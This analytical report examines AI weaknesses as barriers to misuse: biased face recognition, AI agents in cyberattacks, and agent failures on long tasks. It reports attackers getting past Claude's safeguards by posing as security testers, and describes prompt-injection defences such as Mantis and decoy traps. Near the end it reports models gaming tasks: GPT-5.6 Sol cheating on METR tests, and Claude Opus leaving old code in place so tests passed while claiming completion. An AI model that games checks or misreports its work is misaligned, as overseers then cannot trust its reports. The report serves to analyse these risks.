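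This is partly an objection to how companies get their data. To fill a gap in the training data, a developer needs many more pictures of the people the system works badly for. Those people have to give up some privacy so that the system can recognise people like them, and they have no say in who uses it afterwards. Most developers take pictures from the internet instead of approaching people in the street, and so never ask the people in them.

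Samudzi's historical precedent is Polaroid's ID-2 camera. Kodak calibrated its colour film for light skin, and dark faces often came out without detail. The ID-2 boosted the flash by 42% to make up for the extra light that darker skin absorbs. South Africa's apartheid government photographed Black people with the camera for passbooks, which it used to track and control their movements.

People disagree about why Polaroid built the camera. The photographer Adam Broomberg believes the company designed it expressly for this kind of surveillance. Samudzi also mentions a more innocent explanation, that Polaroid hoped to win over Kodak's customers in the confectionery and furniture trades, who had complained that dark chocolate and dark wood photographed badly. Samudzi's evidence doesn't settle the matter. The innocent explanation may be the better precedent, because it would mean that a repair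 made for commercial reasons ended up helping to enforce apartheid. Either way, Samudzi doesn't show that bad photographs had ever hindered the passbook system, so the example shows that a repair can serve an oppressive state, but not how much protection the failure had given.

### Wrongful arrests and Rite Aid

The documented harm comes mostly from false matches, which weakens the case for leaving the failure alone. That case is strongest if the software simply fails to detect people. According to the Federation of American Scientists, at least nine known wrongful arrests in the United States had followed face recognition errors by March 2026, and most of the victims were Black. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin for assault after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, and he spent 17 months in jail. Porcha Woodruff was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking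 when she was eight months pregnant, even though footage showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant.

Nine cases are few compared with the 2,878 arrests that New York's police made with the help of face recognition in their first five years of using it, but these are only the cases that came to light. Not all the victims are Black. A white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and lost her home because she couldn't pay her bills.

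Shops have made the same mistake, with less serious consequences for each person. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for known shoplifters, mainly in disproportionately non-white areas. The system produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers, told them to leave or searched them, including an 11-year-old girl. The Federal Trade Commission found that false matches were more common in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

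Better software would not have prevented all of this. Rite Aid used poor photographs, never tested the system's accuracy and didn't train its staff to expect mistakes. In Gatlin's case, the police steered the victim towards identifying him. New York detectives once searched with a photo of the actor Woody Harrelson because their picture of the suspect was too poor to use and they thought he looked like Harrelson. Still, in each wrongful arrest, police pursued an innocent person because of a false match.

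Samudzi could reply that without the software the police would have arrested some other innocent Black person. That may be true of some investigations, but it is hard to believe of all of them. A wrongful arrest also harms an innocent person at least as much as a correct arrest harms an offender, so even someone who thinks all police use of face recognition is harmful has a reason to want fewer false matches.

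Britain's experience suggests that false matches don't deter police from using face recognition. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the national system was biased. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

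At the current rate of about 25,000 searches a month, the change would cut the number that return possible matches from 14,000 to 3,500. Nobody has published how many of the lost leads were correct. On the laboratory's good photographs, the system still found more than nine people in ten at a strict threshold. But pictures from real crimes tend to get lower scores, so the police may well have lost many true matches along with the false ones. The police knew about the errors and preferred the setting that produced more of them. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, although nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake.

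The protection is also doubtful because a government that wants to recognise a particular group can train software on that group. Algorithms from East Asia do better on East Asian faces than on white ones, while Western algorithms do the reverse. China's government has used face recognition widely to watch the Uyghurs, and the weaknesses of an American algorithm don't protect them.

### Repairs, bans and protocols

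Those who want to repair the systems can argue that the failure harms people who are not suspects. About 131 million Americans use face recognition every day, for example to unlock a phone or open a banking app, and a false non-match locks them out. Police in New Delhi have used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children. The repair also looks feasible. The Federation of American Scientists compared successive versions of leading algorithms and found that some companies had greatly reduced the gap between groups within two or three years. Others had not, and in some cases the ratio between the groups' error rates had grown even as total errors fell.

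Buying newer software would sometimes help. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police database ran version 5.5 when version 5.9 was available, and Cognitec says its later versions are much less biased. In slides on tests up to 2026, Grother of NIST also lists using old algorithms as a risk. Old software keeps the failure in place after a fix is available, but this harms the people it wrongly matches.

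Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, thinks the problem is largely solved. Baker attributes most of the accuracy gap to too little training data and bad lighting, both easy to fix. By 2018 NIST was measuring error rates below 0.2% in good conditions. US Customs and Border Protection, using citizenship as a proxy for race, found that race had a "negligible" effect on its matches, and its error rate for women fell from 1.7% in 2017 to 0.2% in 2019. Baker compares face recognition to a drug that works slightly better in men than in women, where doctors adjust the dose or add a warning and nobody calls the drug sexist.

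These figures are good evidence about false non-matches at borders, where travellers face the camera in decent light, but much weaker evidence about false matches in police searches, where NIST finds the large gaps. Baker is right to doubt that being "difficult to recognize" would lead to more false arrests, but confusing one person with another is a different error that does lead to them.

Baker also argues that police can catch false matches by checking them, and that rules requiring this are "stunningly easy" to write. The Federation of American Scientists disagrees, because the software tends to fail on difficult pictures, where people fail too, and people are worse at recognising faces of races other than their own. New York's police have detailed rules under which a match is only a lead. They still arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the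 attacker the victim first described, after the software suggested him and the victim picked him out of a photo line-up.

British inspectors reached a similar conclusion in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on a report in The Guardian, some investigators didn't know that a match was intelligence and not evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Rules for checking matches are worth having, but the bias can still do harm with them in place.

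Other critics would ban this use however accurate the software becomes. Williams, in *Fitting the description*, argues that researchers should first ask whether systems like face recognition ought to exist at all. San Francisco and Boston forbid their police to use it, and Portland also bars private companies from using it in public places. Montana and Utah require a warrant instead. As safeguards, such laws address Hassein's worry more directly than bad software does, because they can protect protesters from correct matches as well as innocent people from false ones. They also avoid the objection that a deliberately bad system makes everyone equally badly off, because they can still allow face recognition on phones and at passport gates.

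A ban on face recognition covers only the organizations it names, and a city can't stop federal agents from searching a database. A legislature can also repeal a ban, though it has to do so in public.

### Police and immigration use up to late 2026

The bias findings slowed deployment in the United States for a while. Baker, who regrets the slowdown, lists at least five states and many cities that had banned or restricted government use by early 2022. IBM had stopped its face recognition research, and Microsoft and Amazon had suspended sales to police. Baker blames accusations of racism for this, though some opponents objected to surveillance of any kind. Other suppliers remained, including Clearview, which claims to have more than 70 billion images from the internet and is now among the most widely used by American police. About a tenth of US police departments use face recognition.

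Immigration and Customs Enforcement also uses face recognition to identify people and determine their immigration status. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a false match could lead to a citizen being detained or deported. At the border, only US citizens can choose whether to take part. The government deletes their photos after 12 hours but keeps photos of non-citizens for 75 years.

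In Britain, the findings have done little to delay police use of face recognition. Police kept using the biased national system while the Home Office arranged a replacement. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late 2025, more than a year after police chiefs. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing. Use of live cameras has also spread, and 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using them in March 2026, according to POST, Parliament's research office. According to This is The Coast's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*, the home secretary had announced in January that the number of camera vans would rise from 10 to 50. Sky News' *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* (2026) gives the Home Office's figure of more than 1,300 arrests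 in London between January 2024 and September 2025.

Essex was a brief exception. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, reported that the force had suspended its live cameras after the Cambridge study. Big Brother Watch's *Essex Police to resume deploying facial recognition following bias risks* (2026) says the cameras had scanned 2.5 million people by then, and that by 20 March the force had revised its policies, updated the software and was ready to resume.

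The pause in Essex suggests that the failure can also act as a barrier by giving opponents an argument that the police have to answer, even though it hid nobody from the cameras there. But that argument works only until somebody fixes the bias, and then the police resume scanning with a stronger case for it. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against surveillance, also objects that scanning crowds has no place in a democracy, and that objection would still apply if the software were unbiased.

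In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, published on 4 November 2026, the government promised a law setting out when police and other public bodies may use face recognition, and an independent body to enforce the rules. The document also makes clear that ministers want police to adopt more of this technology.

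## AI agents that invented results during cyberattacks

When an AI agent invents results during a cyberattack, it mostly wastes the attacker's time, whereas false face matches mostly hurt people nobody was looking for. Hallucination, in which a model confidently states something made up, therefore looks like a more useful natural barrier than biased face recognition. It hampered at least one large operation in 2025, but about a year later attackers had systems that could break into computers without human direction.

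### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. They got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for security firms and describing the attacks as defensive tests.

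Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials (passwords and digital keys), and the final choice of what to steal. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude worked through a database for two to six hours, and the person's review took five to twenty minutes.

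Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators had to check everything it reported, and Anthropic called this "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks".

The autonomy figure is less reliable than it sounds. Anthropic inferred it from the number, speed and pattern of requests, which at times reached several per second. That is good evidence that software was issuing the commands, but it doesn't show who made the important decisions. Someone who approves only three steps in an operation of a thousand commands may still have determined the outcome. Outsiders also couldn't see the logs. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that it was hard to believe attackers could get these models to do things nobody else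 could.

In Anthropic's later report *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The espionage group used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue, compared with 16 for the median account, but some low-risk accounts used more than 30. According to Guru and colleagues, the group stood out because of the software it had built around Claude, which linked the stages of an attack so that the model could move from one to the next. The group may therefore have got more out of Claude than other people did because it had put in more engineering. This makes the high figure more believable, though Anthropic was interpreting its own data.

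### How false reports limit the number of targets

Having to check each agent's reports limits how many agents an operator can supervise. If an agent works for t minutes between reviews and each review takes c minutes, one person who does nothing but review can keep roughly t/c agents running.

Anthropic's two examples suggest that one full-time reviewer could have overseen perhaps 18 to 30 agents. This assumes that the shortest reviews went with the shortest tasks. In the first example, an hour of work then took two minutes to review, which allows 30 agents per reviewer, while the longest tasks allow 24. For the database work, the figures are 24 and 18. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the review time was spent catching invented results. If false reports had stretched a ten-minute review of a four-hour task to an hour, the same person could have overseen only four agents.

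False reports also increase the time an operator spends checking for each true finding. If each check takes c minutes and a share p of the reports are true, the operator spends c/p minutes per true finding. With five-minute checks, that is ten minutes when half the reports are true and fifty minutes when one in ten is.

The friction from invented results does little to protect a target that an attacker badly wants. It mainly protects the many organisations that would be worth attacking only if an attack took almost no money or effort.

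The limit applies only while a person has to check the results. A program can test whether a password works, but it is much harder to write one that can tell whether a stolen document is valuable or whether anyone could have found the same information with a search engine.

### Why honest users need the same repair

If a developer fixes hallucination for honest users, attackers benefit too. A model uses much the same ability to report correctly whether a stolen password worked as it does to report whether a new program passed its tests.

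Model errors do considerable harm to honest users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Agents' errors can do more harm because agents can act before anyone can intervene, and when several agents work together, one agent's mistake can spread to the rest. Developers try to reduce such errors by letting models look facts up in a database or by training them further for accuracy, but these methods help hackers as well as honest users.

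Network defenders are among those who most need reliable agents. Anthropic gives this as its reason for continuing to release such models, and its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the espionage campaign. TechInformed reports that in a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 of 63 flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43. False reports may hurt defenders more than attackers, because an attacker whose break-in fails can try another target, while a company that installs a bad patch may break a system its customers depend on.

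Developers had strong commercial reasons to reduce hallucinations, which had become less common by February 2026, according to the press release in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

### Attacks in 2026

The barrier still seemed to be in place that month. TechInformed quotes the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as finding that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported". Researchers had seen agents run irrelevant commands, lose track of what they had already done and fail to recover from simple errors, and small errors also add up over a long task.

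The best record of an agent working alone comes from a session on 7 May, which Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described in a report on 30 July. A Chinese-speaking hacker gave a task to an agent running on the Chinese model DeepSeek, inside an open-source framework called Hermes Agent. Unit 42 recovered no further instructions from the hacker in that session. UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* says the hacker sent one instruction and "walked away". That may be true, but the lack of further instructions in the recovered records can't prove it.

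The agent first looked for computers running a program with a known flaw. It found one that was vulnerable, failed to get in, and decided the program wasn't worth more effort. It then compared ten families of products, chose a more popular one, and sampled about 100 of the 25,209 installations it could see in China. Three ran vulnerable versions, but the agent didn't get into any of them, and the records end there. The same hacker, working by hand, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

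Hallucination doesn't seem to have caused the agent's failure. It correctly noted that it was "stuck" because of the targets' settings. Unit 42 thinks the agent would have broken into systems with weaker settings. Unit 42's employer sells protection against such attacks and has a reason to stress the danger, but this conclusion is plausible because the agent had found real flaws and lacked only a way to reach them.

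When the hacker told the agent to start a file server, it shared the hacker's entire home directory with the internet, including keys, target lists and logs of its own sessions. This is how Unit 42 learned about the operation. Better judgement would also prevent this kind of mistake, and investigators would lose some of their best evidence.

Andy Piazza, who directs Unit 42's threat research, says in IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* that most of the AI attacks the team sees "are not very successful".

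Other attackers did better that summer. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) describes an August campaign in which attackers used language models to target hundreds of organisations that ran the print management software PaperCut. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports another case from 2026, in which agents planned, built and carried out a mass credential theft in under six hours.

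In most of the documented intrusions, though, people still did part of the work. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* that agents helped an attacker do weeks of intrusion work in less than a day. Unit 42 found that the attacker left the tactics to the agents, which revised their plans as they went, but the attacker still gave them directions.

Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns in which attackers used AI agents against several kinds of system, in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*. Faisal (2026) summarises their figures in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*. Attackers ran more than ten campaigns between July and September. In each, the attacker broke in by conventional means and then handed over to an agent. One agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity, or roughly one every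 ten seconds.

On 16 November, Google reported a system called exploit_agent. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how it could use a newly published security update to break into an organisation that hadn't installed the update, without a person approving any of the steps. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age that this was the first attacker the company had identified using language models to automate the whole sequence of finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and breaking in. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announced the finding to a wider public.

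Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, reports that investigators found victims' data on the server that hosted the system, along with tools for going further into their networks. But Google didn't disclose how many organisations the system had broken into. It also said that autonomous hacking tools in general still had weaknesses, and that some AI-written exploits failed. People had built and started the system, so human involvement had moved to before the attack. Its operator seemed to be interested mainly in French media, entertainment and education sites.

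"First" here means the first Google had identified. In August, *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, a TechRadar opinion piece by Richard Werner, had already described an intrusion at a major AI infrastructure platform as the work of an autonomous agent from start to finish.

### What wore the barrier down

Better models are part of the explanation. Vanderlee points to their continual improvement, and agents now work through errors that used to need a person's help. But Unit 42 thinks the hacker in the May session chose DeepSeek more for its minimal safety controls than for its ability. Google found that some AI-written exploits failed, which also suggests that attackers didn't have to wait for models to stop making mistakes.

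The surrounding software also improved and became easier to get. The espionage group in 2025 had to build its own. A year later, attackers were using Cairn, an open-source agent framework, according to Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026). EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) notes that human operators still ran the campaign's 25 operations, which targeted at least 19 organisations and got into or took data from ten.

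Automatic checking probably mattered most for attacks on large numbers of targets. Attempting a break-in shows whether an agent has found a way in. If the agent is wrong about this, the attempt fails and the system moves on, which uses some computing time but none of the operator's attention. In the earlier formula, c falls to nearly zero, which removes the limit on the number of agents.

Once that happens, an attacker can tolerate a high failure rate. Suppose one attempt in a hundred works. An attacker with 30 targets will probably get nothing, while one with 3,000 can expect about 30 successes. Consistent with this, John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat team, told Newsweek that attackers are mostly still going after known flaws that nobody has fixed, but much faster and on a larger scale.

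None of these reports tests the three explanations separately, so this ranking is an inference from how the attacks worked. The sample is also skewed toward careless attackers, because Unit 42 and Google both learned a great deal from servers that attackers had left exposed. More careful attackers may have had reliable agents earlier.

Part of the barrier remains where a program can't check the agent's answer. In 2025 Claude mistook public information for secrets, an error that trying to log in would not have caught. A spy agency that wants to know what a stolen archive means will probably still have someone check the agent's summary. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that well-resourced state groups keep an edge in long, targeted operations. That would make sense if such operations still depend on human judgement.

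Even in that kind of work, one person can now run many operations. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes a single operator who ran 66 operations in sixteen days and reached 48 systems. VULONE is a security vendor describing its own discovery, and an "operation" could be fairly small. If the count is roughly right, though, this operator ran more than twice as many operations as the whole 2025 espionage campaign had targets.

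No single developer could have kept the barrier in place, because the hacker in the May session had set up models from at least half a dozen companies and would have moved to whichever was most reliable. Safeguards were more selective, since they did not make the models worse for other customers. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its systems had refused requests that broke its rules and had disabled an account it links to the campaign. But the hacker could also get around these safeguards by turning to DeepSeek.

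### Agents that obey the text they read

Attacking agents have a second weakness, which defenders have tried to exploit. An agent reads web pages, files and messages as it works, and it may treat instructions in them as if they came from its user. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection. It is a serious danger to honest users, because an agent sorting someone's email could read a message with hidden instructions to forward the rest of the inbox to a stranger.

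A hacking agent is exposed in the same way, because it has to read replies from the computers it attacks, and the defender controls those replies. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) used this weakness to build a defence called Mantis. It sets up decoy services that look easy to break into. Once an agent has broken into one, which is good evidence that it isn't there by accident, the decoy's reply includes instructions that a human wouldn't see.

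Mantis can use those instructions to lead the agent into an endless series of pointless actions, which wastes the attacker's time and runs up their bill for the model, or to get the agent to give the defender access to the attacker's computer. In tests with models from OpenAI and Anthropic that were current in 2024, Mantis worked more than 95% of the time. Pasquini and colleagues ran these tests in isolated environments, partly because breaking into an attacker's computer raises legal and ethical problems even in response to an attack.

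Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky developed a wider set of tricks in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (2025) for hiding valuable assets from agents, planting attractive fakes and setting traps. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that these defences exploit agents' biases and limited memory, so they don't all depend on the agent following planted instructions.

Gullibility had two advantages over hallucination as a barrier to misuse. It could stop an attack completely, whereas invented results only slowed one down, and it did not affect an honest agent that never touched a decoy. But it also made other misuse easier. A criminal who hijacks an honest person's agent exploits the same weakness as Mantis, and has far more agents to choose from. There is therefore a strong case for fixing gullibility even if the only goal is to prevent misuse.

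By November 2026, developers had made models and their surrounding software increasingly resistant to injected instructions, according to *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026). Two of the team, Pasquini and Ateniese, had helped to invent Mantis, an earlier defence that relies on prompt injection, but their new method is designed to work without it. The change strongly suggests that the old defence is becoming less effective, although the paper doesn't measure how well Mantis works against current models.

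### Deception without commands

False information can still mislead an agent that has been trained to ignore commands in the text it reads. The agent has to treat most file names, error messages and passwords as genuine to complete its task. Most of the defences from 2026 therefore give attacking agents false information or make them reveal something about themselves.

The traps in *Say Shibboleth* offer something an attacker would want, such as login keys, but require some writing first. For example, a fake service may require a short record explaining a change. Models write these records in recognisably different styles, which allowed the method to identify the right model out of 15 candidates 90% to 92% of the time. Other traps monitor how the software around the model behaves, and these identified the software correctly in 92% of runs, with four candidates. When the researchers told six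 of the models to give a false name, the models' writing still provided useful clues to their identity. The traps help defenders identify what is attacking them, but they don't stop the attack.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested whether decoys prevent anything. The test system held protected records, and one page leaked a working key to them. In a first trial with two kinds of decoy, a small model ignored the decoys, read the leaked key and took the records in six requests. Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with an even smaller model:

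| Set-up | Sessions in which the agent took the records | Sessions in which the system cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| The page leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The leak is closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A fake key with an alarm replaces the real one | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Only closing the leak prevented attacks from succeeding. The fake key revealed who was attacking and let the system shut them out, but it worked only because it was placed where the agent was bound to look. The test used tiny models and a single artificial target, and seeing no successes in 20 sessions is compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%. Larger models would probably find other ways in.

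If this result holds more widely, making models less gullible hurts defenders less than the 95% figure for Mantis suggests, because they have a better option whenever they know where the vulnerability is. Mantis was meant for cases where they don't, and *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* describes a successor for the same cases. Once the system confirms that a visitor is an attacker, it sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the site, so even a working exploit compromises only the copy.

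It isn't clear how long agents will keep falling for such traps. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues cite a hacking agent that identified 97% of common decoys when its instructions listed the signs to look for, and 19% without the list. But *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* cites 2026 work by Prinos and colleagues in which agents kept acting on traps that they had said they recognised.

Decoys can also catch honest agents. In one of Ghifiardi's later trials, an honest agent had the correct key in its instructions but found the fake one and used it instead, and the system locked it out.

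## Failure on long tasks and the dispute over repairing it

AI agents have usually done worse on longer tasks. This limits misuse that requires many steps, such as breaking into a company's network. It also limits what paying customers can do, so developers have a strong reason to fix it. Some safety researchers want to help them. In a 2025 post called *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Abram Demski argued that AI which produces convincing but wrong work could lead its developers to make a fatal mistake. Steven Byrnes replied that fixing this would supply most of what dangerous AI still lacked.

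### How small errors add up

Long tasks can fail even if an agent rarely makes mistakes. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. Its chance of completing n steps is then

pⁿ

and the number of steps it can complete half the time is

ln(0.5) / ln(p)

which is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate. For three levels of reliability, this gives:

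| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

The second agent makes a tenth as many mistakes as the first, so it can manage tasks ten times as long, but someone who watched both take a few steps could hardly tell them apart. A repair that looks minor in a chat can therefore make a much longer attack possible.

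The formula is too pessimistic about agents that notice their mistakes. If an agent catches and corrects a share c of them, the error rate that matters falls to

(1 − p) × (1 − c)

An agent that gets 99% of steps right and corrects 90% of its mistakes does as well as one that gets 99.9% right and corrects none. So an agent can become good at long tasks without making fewer mistakes, as long as something shows it where it went wrong. Programmers and hackers get plenty of these signals from error messages and failed logins.

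### METR's time horizons

METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, because nobody can say how many steps most tasks have. Its researchers proposed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding. The horizon measures difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in much less than two hours.

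METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as the human time t increases:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

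The horizon h is the value of t at which the chance of success is one half, and b determines how steeply that chance falls as t grows. The professionals average about five years of experience but have never seen the task before. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who knew the code might do it faster.

METR's results suggest that random slips are only part of the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take people that long. If each attempt at such a task had an independent 50% chance of success, all six attempts would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. But on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. The model probably fails many long tasks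 because they include something it can't do. If so, a criminal who needs one specific job done may gain nothing by running the agent again.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another departure from the formula, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. If only accumulated slips mattered, both would have required the same tenfold cut in errors.

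### The figures for 2026

Horizons grew so fast in early 2026 that METR's tests could no longer measure them properly. In January, the longest was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that month that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

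In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these numbers robust.

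METR published an expanded set of tests on 20 November in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks are much longer, and some call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

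The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one professional and another would make each horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

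A bigger problem is that agents do much worse in ordinary work than in METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none of the models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

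METR's original tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while most jobs depend on background knowledge and other people. In follow-up work, METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. As with cyberattacks, the barrier to misuse is probably stronger where no program can confirm success, for example in a fraud that requires months of learning how a company works.

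### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent that fails may make the same mistake every time or a different one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the two separately using a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "incoherence". In the simplest case, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and a model gets a question right a share q of the time. The error is then 1 − q, the squared bias is (1 − q)² and the variance is q × (1 − q), so the incoherence is q. A model that is always wrong has an incoherence of 0, and one that is right half the time has an incoherence of 0.5.

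Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Their most robust finding was that inconsistent errors made up a larger share of the total the longer the models reasoned or acted. The effect was strongest when a model spontaneously thought about a question for longer than usual. Larger models' errors were more consistent on easy tasks but not on hard ones, so making models larger didn't reliably reduce the inconsistency.

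Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a simple optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As the models got larger, they learned what to aim for faster than they learned to move towards it steadily. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

The research dates from summer 2025, when GPT-5's horizon of just over two hours was about the best available. Models that can do tasks several times as long may fail differently. METR's results for GPT-5 also look more consistent than one might expect. If GPT-5 always failed a third of the two-hour tasks and got another third right about half the time, only about a sixth of its error was variance. This doesn't contradict the study, which is about how variance's share of error changes with longer reasoning.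 Scoring tasks as passed or failed also doesn't capture the different ways a model can fail the same task.

Inconsistent errors are easier to get around. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts reduced them, though they note that this may be impractical when an agent takes actions it can't undo. A student can ask a model the same question five times and take the most common answer, but a hacker who needs to stay hidden has less freedom to retry, because one clumsy attempt may set off an alarm. The barrier therefore lasts longer for attacks that depend on stealth than for those where a failed attempt has no consequences.

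### Work that only looks finished

Some consistent failures on long tasks are more worrying because the model makes bad work look good. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one safety researcher's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down problems. This was worst on large, difficult tasks that a program couldn't easily check.

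In one case the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. In its summary, it described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When the researcher asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

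Using a second model to review the work helped, but the first model's write-up sometimes misled the reviewer. With prompts and checks designed for each problem, the researcher solved roughly 80% of one part of it and 50% of another. The researcher's use was unusual in that agents often ran for long periods at the limit of their abilities. People who closely supervise an agent on ordinary programming probably see less of this. These models were also several releases old by November 2026.

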